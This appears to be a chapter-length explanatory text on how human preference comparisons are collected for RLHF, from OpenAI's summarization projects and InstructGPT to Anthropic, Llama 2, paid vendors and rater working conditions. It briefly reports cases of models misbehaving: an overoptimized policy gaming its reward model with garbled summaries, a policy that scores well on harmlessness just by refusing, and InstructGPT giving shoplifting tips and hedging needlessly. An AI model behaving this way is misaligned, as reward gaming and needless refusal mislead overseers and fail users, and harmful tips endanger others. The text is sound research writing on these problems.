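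The project collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of raters' time. On the part of the data with the most researcher labels, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Over the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

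These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because random choice between two summaries gives 50% agreement, compared with 25% in the 2019 setup. A rough way to compare them is to measure how far agreement rose from chance towards 100%. For Reddit summaries, agreement among researchers covered just under half of that distance in both years. Agreement between researchers and raters covered 17% of it in 2019, or 28% using the figure in the paper's main text, and 46% over the 2020 training set. The 2020 figures are somewhat inflated because they exclude comparisons on which anyone was indifferent. Still, the task seems to have stayed about as ambiguous, while the raters' choices moved much closer to the researchers'.

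The reward model got no better when the researchers filtered out raters with poorer agreement, and it got worse when they filtered out low-confidence labels. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually bought only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

### What the new labels achieved

Raters preferred summaries from the smaller of two models trained on these labels to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and summaries from the larger about 70% of the time. For a model trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%, even though it was ten times as large as the smaller model. Raters from the project again did the judging, but this time the researchers could show that they agreed with the raters 73% of the time.

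Copying was no longer a problem. By one measure of overlap with the post, the larger model copied slightly less than an imitation-trained model of the same size (46% against 49%). Better raters may not be the only reason, because every policy in the 2020 project started from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same starting point in 2019, and it cut the copying of whole sentences from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news, even with labels from Scale's freelancers.

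The raters' choices are better evidence that they had changed. Given two summaries from the same imitation-trained model, the 2020 raters chose the one with more copied text 58% of the time, and the researchers chose it 62% of the time. If the raters still used copying as a shortcut, they did so no more than the researchers.

Raters tended to favor longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which system wrote each summary and how the lengths compared. The larger model's win rate against human-written summaries was 70%, but the estimated rate at equal lengths was 65%. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

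Whether the raters were wrong to prefer longer summaries depends on what the summary is for. A longer summary can cover more of the post, which helps someone who will never read it, but someone deciding whether to open the post may want fewer words. Checking raters against researchers could not settle this, because both groups slightly preferred longer summaries. In the comparisons between summaries from one model, researchers chose the longer summary about 56% of the time and raters about 54%.

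The project's overoptimization experiment, described earlier, produced a different kind of failure. In one post, an athletic 28-year-old wondered if it was too late to take up gymnastics. The most heavily optimized policy began its summary "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It ended this summary, like nearly all its others, with a rude plea for help. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model was about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the project's two final policies.

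Raters disliked these summaries, so another batch of comparisons could have corrected the reward model. The 2019 raters preferred the copied summaries, so more comparisons from them could not have corrected the copying.

Collecting comparisons in batches leaves more room for this kind of error than collecting them online. More than half of the 2020 comparisons involved only summaries written by humans or by two early imitation-trained models. Fewer than a quarter included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

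### Whose judgment the raters learned

The two projects are good evidence that researchers can train raters to judge summaries more as the researchers do, but they don't show that either the raters or the researchers judged as a summary's readers would. Neither project asked Reddit users which summaries they found useful, or tested what anyone had understood from them. The 2020 instructions included a table explaining Reddit slang, which suggests that the researchers didn't expect raters to be regular Reddit users.

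Stiennon and colleagues include a difficult case from a wedding-planning forum. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. She is afraid she will cry about not having a mother and cause offense. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary covers both problems but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other accurately reports her fear but leaves out much of the rest. Four raters chose the first summary and three the second. Checking their choices against a researcher's would show which matched the project's standard, but not which summary would get the woman better advice.

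Raters interpreted the summary before reading the post, which brought them a little closer to the position of someone who reads only the summary. But they made their final choice after reading the post, when they could no longer easily tell what the summary alone would convey.

Later research on medical summaries shows that people's ratings don't always reflect how well they understand what they read. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 people without medical training to read plain-language summaries of research, some written by people and others by a language model. The participants rated the two kinds about equally for simplicity, coherence and other qualities, but answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human-written ones.

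The ratings were still informative, since higher ratings on each of the five qualities went with better comprehension. The language model's summaries were also longer, and a separate recall test found no significant difference. But these participants were the kind of people the summaries were written for, and even their ratings missed the difference that appeared in their answers to the questions. Replacing detached raters with real readers would therefore not be enough if the readers only said which summary seemed better.

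The best summary can also depend on what the reader needs it for, so a rater asked only for the "best" summary has to guess which use matters. Pu (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, had people use summaries to answer questions about a text, classify it, and judge how similar it was to another. Summaries helped more with classification and similarity, which needed only an overall impression, than with answering questions. Models fine-tuned for summarization ranked in a similar order on all three tasks. Models without such training wrote more general summaries, which were better suited to classification and similarity than to questions.

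Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, they argued that the people the model affects should help define good behavior and be hired as raters.

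## Collecting rankings for open-ended requests: InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continues whatever text it receives, to carry out any request a customer might type, such as writing a Facebook ad or suggesting ten science fiction books. They kept the procedure from the 2020 summarization project, in which raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. But the task was no longer always to summarize, and no list of six qualities could define a good answer to every request. The results therefore depended much more on which prompts the researchers chose and what they told raters to value.

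### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI's customers could connect their own software to its models through an API, or type requests on a web page called the Playground. The researchers took customer prompts only from the Playground, where it was easier to get informed consent. Whenever users switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert told them that OpenAI might train future models on their prompts. The prompts therefore came from people trying out the model rather than from customers' finished products.

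This source was useful only once customers had a model that followed instructions. People using the original GPT-3 often wrote the start of a document for it to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped after the second name. Raters therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. They invented tasks of their choice, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that people had described when applying to join the API's waitlist. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate rater first turned the applications into vague descriptions of tasks. OpenAI released a model trained on this material in January 2021, and most later prompts came from customers using it.

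The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and they removed personal information from the training data. They also kept at most 200 prompts per user so that no single customer could dominate the dataset, though the paper's appendix gives the limit as roughly 200 per organization. No customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

The remaining prompts went into three training sets:

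| Purpose | Prompts written by raters | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations: raters write a good answer for the model to imitate | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings: raters order several answers to train the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning: the reward model scores the answers | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Raters wrote 89% of the prompts for demonstrations, but customers wrote 80% of those for rankings. The number of demonstration prompts written by raters is somewhat inflated because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by recombining its worked examples.

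According to the raters, 46% of customer requests asked the model to generate text such as a story or an email. Another 12% were general questions and 11% asked for ideas. Only 4% asked for a summary, so the earlier projects had covered a small part of what customers wanted.

Many requests were short, and raters had to infer what the user wanted. Half of the ranking prompts were no longer than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a quarter were no longer than 20. Raters marked about 8% of the prompts as ambiguous. The researchers told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and generally to skip requests that required expertise they lacked. But the prompts for reinforcement learning needed no human labels, so the reward model presumably scored answers to the kinds of requests raters had skipped.

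### Choosing about 40 raters

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Some customer prompts were toxic, sexual, violent or political, so the researchers wanted people who would notice harmful text and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They gave candidates a screening test with four parts:

1. Candidates marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, and the researchers compared these marks with their own.
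2. Candidates ranked several answers to customer prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own choices.
3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed careful handling, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average score of 6 on the third, but did not apply these cutoffs strictly. They included the fourth part because they could not legally hire people based on demographic criteria and wanted the team as a whole to recognize sensitive content in many areas.

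The test partly selected people who already judged as the researchers did. *Structured Like a Language Model* (Magee, Arora and Munn, 2022) argues that the researchers passed their own judgments on to the model by selecting and instructing contractors. Ouyang and colleagues largely accept this, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', since they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

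Nineteen raters, about half the team, answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. All 19 said the instructions were clear, but raters who found the work confusing or unpleasant may have been less likely to respond.

### What raters were told to value

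The researchers asked raters to consider whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. They put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because this was what they "really care about".

They did not use the second order for training because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Whether a request is harmful can depend on its purpose. Toxic text from a chatbot could hurt people, for example, but a developer might need such text to train a toxicity filter. The researchers also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests, and they left the problem for later work.

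InstructGPT largely followed instructions, even harmful ones. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model offered tips. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to prioritizing helpfulness in training. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less toxic without that request and much more toxic when asked to be offensive.

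The instructions for the final evaluation define the three qualities through examples. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if the user phrased it badly, and does not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful summary contains no invented details. A harmless answer avoids bad real-world advice as well as abuse and violence.

When these qualities conflicted, raters were usually supposed to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could prefer the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were supposed to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Raters had to judge for themselves what counted as "much" and "slightly".

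*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) is partly based on OpenAI's instructions, but it told raters that "helpful" meant "whatever answer you personally find more useful". A rater who hates long answers should follow that preference under Lambert's wording, but should first consider whether the user wanted a long answer under OpenAI's.

Instructions to raters can also have unintended effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the outcome could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty.

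Their explanation is plausible. If raters often prefer cautious answers to uncertain questions, the reward model may learn to reward cautious phrases even in answers to easy questions. But the researchers did not test this, which would have required collecting a second set of rankings under different instructions and training another model on them. They say the effect of different instructions needs more study.

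Some of these mistakes may have come from the training prompts rather than the instructions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories as if the premise were true. The researchers suspect this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. Raters could not have corrected that shortage, however carefully they ranked the answers.

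### Turning one ranking into many comparisons

Raters saw four to nine responses to each prompt. They gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. They then ranked all the responses from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs from the reward model's training data.

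Like the best-of-four choices of 2019, ranking makes good use of a rater's reading time, but it also orders all the answers. With $K$ answers, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Four answers therefore give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, and nine give 9 × 8 / 2 = 36. The 33,207 ranking prompts would have produced about 199,000 comparisons with four answers each, or about 1.2 million with nine, before ties were removed.

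These comparisons contain less information than the same number of separate judgments. If a rater orders four answers A, B, C, D, the choices of A over B, B over C and C over D determine the other three pairs. A single ranking mistake can also produce several wrong comparisons, such as eight when a rater accidentally puts the worst of nine answers at the top.

The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through it. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs. When those pairs are scattered through the dataset, training can adjust the reward model on the same answer eight separate times. The model can then memorize which particular answers won instead of learning what made them better.

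The solution was to keep every pair from one prompt in the same training batch (the group of examples used for a single update of the model) and average their Bradley-Terry losses.

Each answer now contributes to only one adjustment per pass. The averaging also keeps prompts with more answers from counting for more, since each pair gets 1/36 of its prompt's weight when there are nine answers and 1/6 when there are four. Training also takes less computation, because the reward model can score each of the nine answers once and reuse that score in the eight pairs that include it. A batch contained 64 prompts, and so at most 2,304 comparisons (64 × 36).

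This removed the overfitting within a single pass over the data, but further passes still caused it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore stopped after one pass, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the most common practice for reward models.

Splitting a ranking into pairs is not the most efficient way to use it. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers,

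$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}}$$

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the chance of choosing A first is 67% and the chance of then choosing B is 73%, so the chance of this exact ranking is 49%.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods approach the true scores as the data grows, but that fitting the whole ranking gives estimates with less random variation. Their proof assumes that raters choose according to the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Real raters and reward models don't fully meet these assumptions, so the result supports OpenAI's shortcut as a reasonable approximation but doesn't show how much data it wasted.

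### How raters judged the trained models

The main evaluation used prompts from customers whose requests had not appeared in training. Raters compared each model's answers with those of a baseline, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations. By this measure, raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

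The researchers also compared the largest InstructGPT model with GPT-3 of the same size. Raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). The original GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so the comparison was not entirely fair. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prefix with examples of the behavior they wanted, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one with the highest reward model score.

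Both of these figures combine the effects of demonstrations and rankings. InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against the common baseline, which was trained on demonstrations but not rankings, is better evidence of what the rankings added.

The test prompts may also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

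Using customers' requests also seems to have mattered. The researchers trained two more copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, though, because neither of the other models was trained on rankings.

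On tasks where the answer should use only material from the prompt, such as summaries, raters also found made-up information less often in InstructGPT's answers (21%) than in GPT-3's (41%). They could check these answers against the prompt, which makes this finding more reliable than a general preference.

OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it trained these API models on the same human feedback but with a slightly different method, so the InstructGPT paper's percentages don't apply to them exactly.

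### Testing the model on other raters

As in the summarization projects, the raters who judged the model had also produced its training data, so a high win rate might just mean that the model had learned those 40 people's preferences. To check this, the researchers hired a separate group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and used none of their judgments for training. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters.

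The held-out raters also agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6% for the training raters. The margins of error are about 1.5 points or less, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain it. The screening test may not have made raters agree more, or the held-out raters may have judged pairs with more obvious differences.

In another test, the researchers divided the training raters into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups, measured how often it predicted the choices of the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. The reward models predicted 69.6% of choices by raters in the unseen group and 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups they had learned from. The small drop suggests that the whole team shared most of the preferences the models learned. Much higher accuracy would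 be hard to reach, because the raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

Both tests are good evidence that the model had not just memorized individual raters' quirks. But the raters in all five groups had passed the same screening test and asked questions in the same chat room. The held-out raters had not passed that test, but they were contractors from the same vendors and did the same paid job.

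Neither the training raters nor the held-out raters had written the customers' prompts or could see where the answers would appear. If contractors in this position tend to overrate long, confident answers, the held-out raters will also prefer a model that has learned to write them, and the test will look like a success. The researchers would have had to ask customers to judge answers to their own requests to find out whether users agreed. Ouyang and colleagues describe the held-out test as an initial study and say broader groups of users still need testing.

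Even customers would not have represented everyone the model affected. A company might want a chatbot that keeps visitors on its website as long as possible, while the visitors want a quick answer. OpenAI's customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which favored people in the employees' networks. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that none of these influences guaranteed a model aligned with any broader group.

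### What one label per comparison hides

To save money, the researchers had only one rater judge most comparisons, as in the 2020 summarization project. A single label does not show whether nearly everyone would have made that choice or only slightly more than half.

The overall agreement rate does not settle this either. Very different patterns of disagreement can produce a rate of 72.6%:

- Every rater makes the usual choice about 84% of the time on every pair, with occasional slips. Two raters then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%.
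- Raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the other 55%. They agree on all of the first kind and half of the second, which also comes to about 73%.
- Six or seven of the 40 raters want something different from the rest and make the opposite choice every time. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is again about 73%.

These cases are simplified, and the real data was probably a mixture of them, but they call for different responses. Occasional slips mostly cancel out over many comparisons. An even split may mean that the answers are equally good, or that the request is ambiguous and the model should ask what the user wants. A consistent minority may have a good reason to disagree, but the reward model will learn to score answers mainly by the majority's preferences.

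Ouyang and colleagues give the example of text that disproportionately affects a minority group, where they might want to give more weight to raters from that group. With only one label per comparison, the label depends on which rater received the pair. A label from a member of the group records that person's view but doesn't show that most other raters would have disagreed, and if the pair went to someone outside the group, the group's objection is never recorded.

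## Running collection at scale: batches, vendors, costs and working conditions

After InstructGPT, developers began collecting new comparisons for each model, and many bought them from outside companies. They collected in batches, as OpenAI had for its second summarization project, but more often and in much larger numbers. Projects at Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 show how this worked before buying labels became routine.

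### Live conversations at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had raters write their own prompts while chatting with a language model. For each prompt, the rater saw two responses, chose one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the raters marked their choices on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

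These raters wrote the requests themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger meant. But they were paid to write them and often had no real use for the answers. Lambert also asks whether the labels reward agreement with the rater when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, a question inspired by John Schulman, who worked on the overoptimization study at OpenAI. Giving the two jobs to different people would make live conversations impractical.

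The raters worked in two modes. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response, so that the researchers could see how badly the model might behave. Choosing the more harmful response caused a problem in training, because the data contained almost no examples of a thoughtful reply beyond the first exchange of a hostile conversation, and a policy could score well on harmlessness just by refusing to answer. Bai and colleagues recommended that raters in future projects mostly choose the better response in both modes.

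The researchers largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They recruited from Upwork and from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and about 20 prolific raters produced around 80% of the data. The researchers assessed raters by reading what they wrote in the conversations, assuming that good writers with interesting requests would also be good judges. They later compared about 320 of the raters' choices with their own and agreed with 63% of them. They call this poor compared with the agreement in OpenAI's second summarization project and InstructGPT, though they suspect that the sample was unusually difficult.

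Ordinary quality checks did not suit open-ended conversations. When raters reviewed each other's work, those who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because their pairs of responses were harder to tell apart. A low score could therefore result from careless rating or from a difficult but worthwhile question.

The model also changed during collection. The first 86,000 or so comparisons used a model not yet trained on any comparisons. For the next 54,000, an early reward model picked the best of several responses, usually 16, to show the rater. The last 22,000 used RLHF-trained policies, which the researchers replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks.

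To test whether the newer data was better, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons, about 44,000 each. One set came entirely from the first stage, and the other drew equally from all three. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The researchers kept all other settings the same, so neither dataset size nor training settings can explain the result. More experienced raters might explain some of it, since the researchers think rater quality probably improved as the project went on.

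### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, and the final three made up 45% of the total. The batches grew because Meta added raters and existing raters became faster. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model during this period.

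Meta's raters, like Anthropic's, wrote their own prompts and chose between two responses. But Meta's way of choosing raters was closer to OpenAI's. Candidates took four tests, one of which required them to match the Llama 2 team's judgments on more than 26 of 31 questions.

Raters also marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta used this information in training by adding a margin, $m$, to the Bradley-Terry loss:

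$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

If the chosen response scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the loss without a margin is 0.31. If the rater marked the response as significantly better and $m$ is 1, the loss rises to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. If the rater was unsure, $m$ is 0 and the loss stays at 0.31.

On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the margin raised the reward model's accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%. Margins up to three times as large gave 62.9% and made the scores more extreme, which can disrupt the reinforcement learning that follows. This may be one reason developers who record preference strength often don't use it.

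### Why labels lose value as the model improves

Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts to write responses unlike those it was trained on, so they collected new comparisons from the latest model before each round of training. Suppose an early model often ignores the question. Raters choose the responses that answer it, and the reward model learns to reward answering. A few weeks later, both responses in nearly every pair answer the question, but one gives a wrong date. The old labels do little to help the reward model tell these two apart.

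The new comparisons are harder to make. At Meta, the share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly different or unsure rose sharply over the 14 batches. The helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of choices on helpfulness pairs with a significant difference, but only 55% on pairs with a negligible one, little better than guessing. Anthropic's final reward model similarly predicted 74% of choices between the first model's responses, but 67% of choices between those from the latest policies. Better models were one reason for the change at Meta. Another was that the team asked raters to begin with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones.

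So developers need fresh labels most when each label is least reliable, but old labels don't become useless. Touvron and colleagues kept public comparison datasets in their training mix and saw no harm, though most of these comparisons were of other models' responses or text written by people. A third of the comparisons in Anthropic's successful mixture came from the first model. Lambert considers on-policy data particularly important but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". There is good evidence that adding fresh comparisons helps, but much weaker evidence that developers should discard the old ones.

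### Buying six weeks of comparisons

Most of what outsiders know about buying preference data comes from people who have done it. Lambert's textbook gives an unusually frank account, but it describes one person's experience of a fast-changing market, so other contracts may differ.

A developer first has to find a vendor willing to take the job. Vendors can organize only a limited number of raters at once, and they favor large budgets and famous customers. They often discount the first batches to attract new buyers. The default contract may also contain easy-to-miss terms that forbid the customer from publishing what it makes with the data.

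The developer and vendor then agree on instructions, which can be long documents covering priorities and unusual cases. The vendor schedules its raters weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and programming. A developer whose model won't be ready in time can't always postpone.

The vendor delivers labels weekly, typically for about six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks for calibration, inspecting the labels, finding where raters have misunderstood the task and revising the instructions. It usually discards a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. This schedule works only if the developer can train on each batch and evaluate the result before the next batch arrives. Otherwise, it can't tell the vendor what to change.

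Lambert puts the price of a small contract like this at about $500,000. That is nearly 14,000 times the $36 that Christiano and colleagues estimated for 5,000 labels in 2017, but the comparison is loose because Lambert doesn't say how many labels the contract covers.

Lambert says vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver promised data until customers threatened legal or financial action. Inexperienced customers may reach the final weeks of a contract with a model they don't trust and still have to collect comparisons of its responses. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model.

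The fixed schedule makes it harder to keep labels current. Under a six-week contract, the vendor's schedule partly determines which version of the model raters see, and a training delay can leave the developer with labels for a version it has already abandoned.

### A documented example: HelpSteer3-Preference

Wang and colleagues published both the data and the instructions for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, which allows a closer look at bought labels. The dataset contains 40,476 items. Two vendors, Scale AI and the translation company Translated, supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics items, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency in the language for items in other languages.

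The work was much slower than picking a video clip. The average item contained about 6,000 characters of conversation and responses, or roughly 1,000 English words. Raters scored each response on five qualities, wrote 50 to 250 words justifying its helpfulness score, then chose between the two responses and explained their choice.

The researchers had three to five people judge each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three labels closest to one another, discarded the item if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. If five raters give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the procedure keeps 2, 2 and 1, whose average rounds to 2, so the dataset records the second response as better. The final score doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the first response, one of them strongly.

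This filtering removes careless answers, but it also removes sincere disagreement. The raters' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.89 out of 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the high score partly to the filtering, along with strict recruitment and the removal of raters who performed badly. The score is therefore not a good estimate of how often two qualified people would agree if nobody removed the outliers.

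The number of raters also affects whose taste the data reflects. More than 6,400 people rated the HelpSteer3-Preference items, averaging roughly 20 to 30 retained items each. At Anthropic, about 20 people supplied most of the data. A large pool keeps any one person's habits from dominating, but each rater gets less practice and feedback.

The vendor may matter as well. Scale AI's raters mostly marked one response as clearly better, while Translated's raters more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained raters to judge more or less boldly. But each vendor handled different items, and the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so it's unclear from the data whether the training or the items explain the difference.

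The prompts came from real people's conversations with ChatGPT, so nearly all the raters were judging responses to someone else's request. Raters also had instructions to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This is a sensible precaution for a public dataset, but a reward model can learn little from the data about the advice that could do the most damage if wrong.

### Who does the work

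Raters in 2025 and 2026 range from low-paid data workers to lawyers. Americans made up 57% of the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference's general items. For code, the largest shares of raters came from the US (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%).

At the upper end of the market, companies such as Mercor recruit professionals to produce and grade training data. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes workers in this part of the market as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them presumably do this work because other work is scarce.

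Other accounts describe much worse conditions. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, calls the work gruelling and low-paid in its title. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinationals, calls data work essential but "largely precarious and invisible". In the United States, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* says workers value the flexibility but face low wages, unpaid training, waiting for work, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. The union has an interest in these disputes, and data work includes many jobs besides comparing responses.

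Advertised rates don't show what a rater earns in a month, because projects can stop without notice. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a marketing writer under the pseudonym Katya. An advertisement offering $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor's website, but she became suspicious and left when the site asked her to do a video interview with an AI system. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply and did the interview. To get the job, she had to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later.

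Her next offer arrived on a Sunday, and the introductory video call came 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She worked until she had to sleep. She judged whether a chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English. Much like a detached rater, she could see the conversations but had to guess who the users were and couldn't see whether their English improved.

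Monitoring has led to legal complaints. The privacy group noyb accuses Scale AI of unlawfully tracking workers on its Outlier platform and subjecting them to invasive biometric checks, according to *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an AI-written summary of the case. These allegations, made under European data protection law, concern workers' privacy rather than the quality of their labels.

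In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Translated says its active raters earn at least their local minimum wage, and Scale AI says it sets pay according to project, skill and local living costs. Neither vendor gives an hourly figure there.

### How working conditions can affect labels

There is little direct evidence that working conditions change labels, and the clearest measurement is of speed. Anthropic paid MTurk raters by the task and Upwork raters by the hour. The two groups of regular raters were about the same size, but the MTurk group produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues say this was partly because per-task pay encouraged quicker conversations and partly because MTurk raters chose to do more work. They found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people paid by the hour, but don't report separate agreement rates for the two groups.

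Touvron and colleagues write that data from different vendors led to "markedly different" model performance. The data consisted of answers that people wrote for the model to imitate, rather than comparisons. They don't say whether pay, training or recruitment caused the difference.

The remaining points are inferences. A rater under time pressure may reward whatever is easiest to assess, such as length or a confident tone, instead of checking a response's claims. Ziegler and colleagues suspected this kind of shortcut when raters preferred copied summaries. Raters who don't know how a vendor evaluates them may guess the expected answer instead of giving their own opinion. Canceling a project abruptly also disperses raters who have just learned the instructions, so the next project has to pay for calibration again.

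Raters may also ask a chatbot to choose for them. Wang and colleagues banned AI tools, and both vendors took measures to enforce the ban. Such a ban shows that the buyer takes the risk seriously, but not how often raters break it. If a rater pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the developer doesn't get the human judgment it paid for. Checking agreement might not reveal this, because raters using the same chatbot would tend to agree with one another. A procedure that keeps the three closest labels could then discard labels from people who did the work themselves.

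### What people still judge

Developers now have several substitutes for a paid rater's choice. When a program can check answers, as in mathematics, they can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert gives a less obvious example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem once with the letter rule and once without it, then labels the first poem as chosen and the second as rejected, without anyone having to read either.

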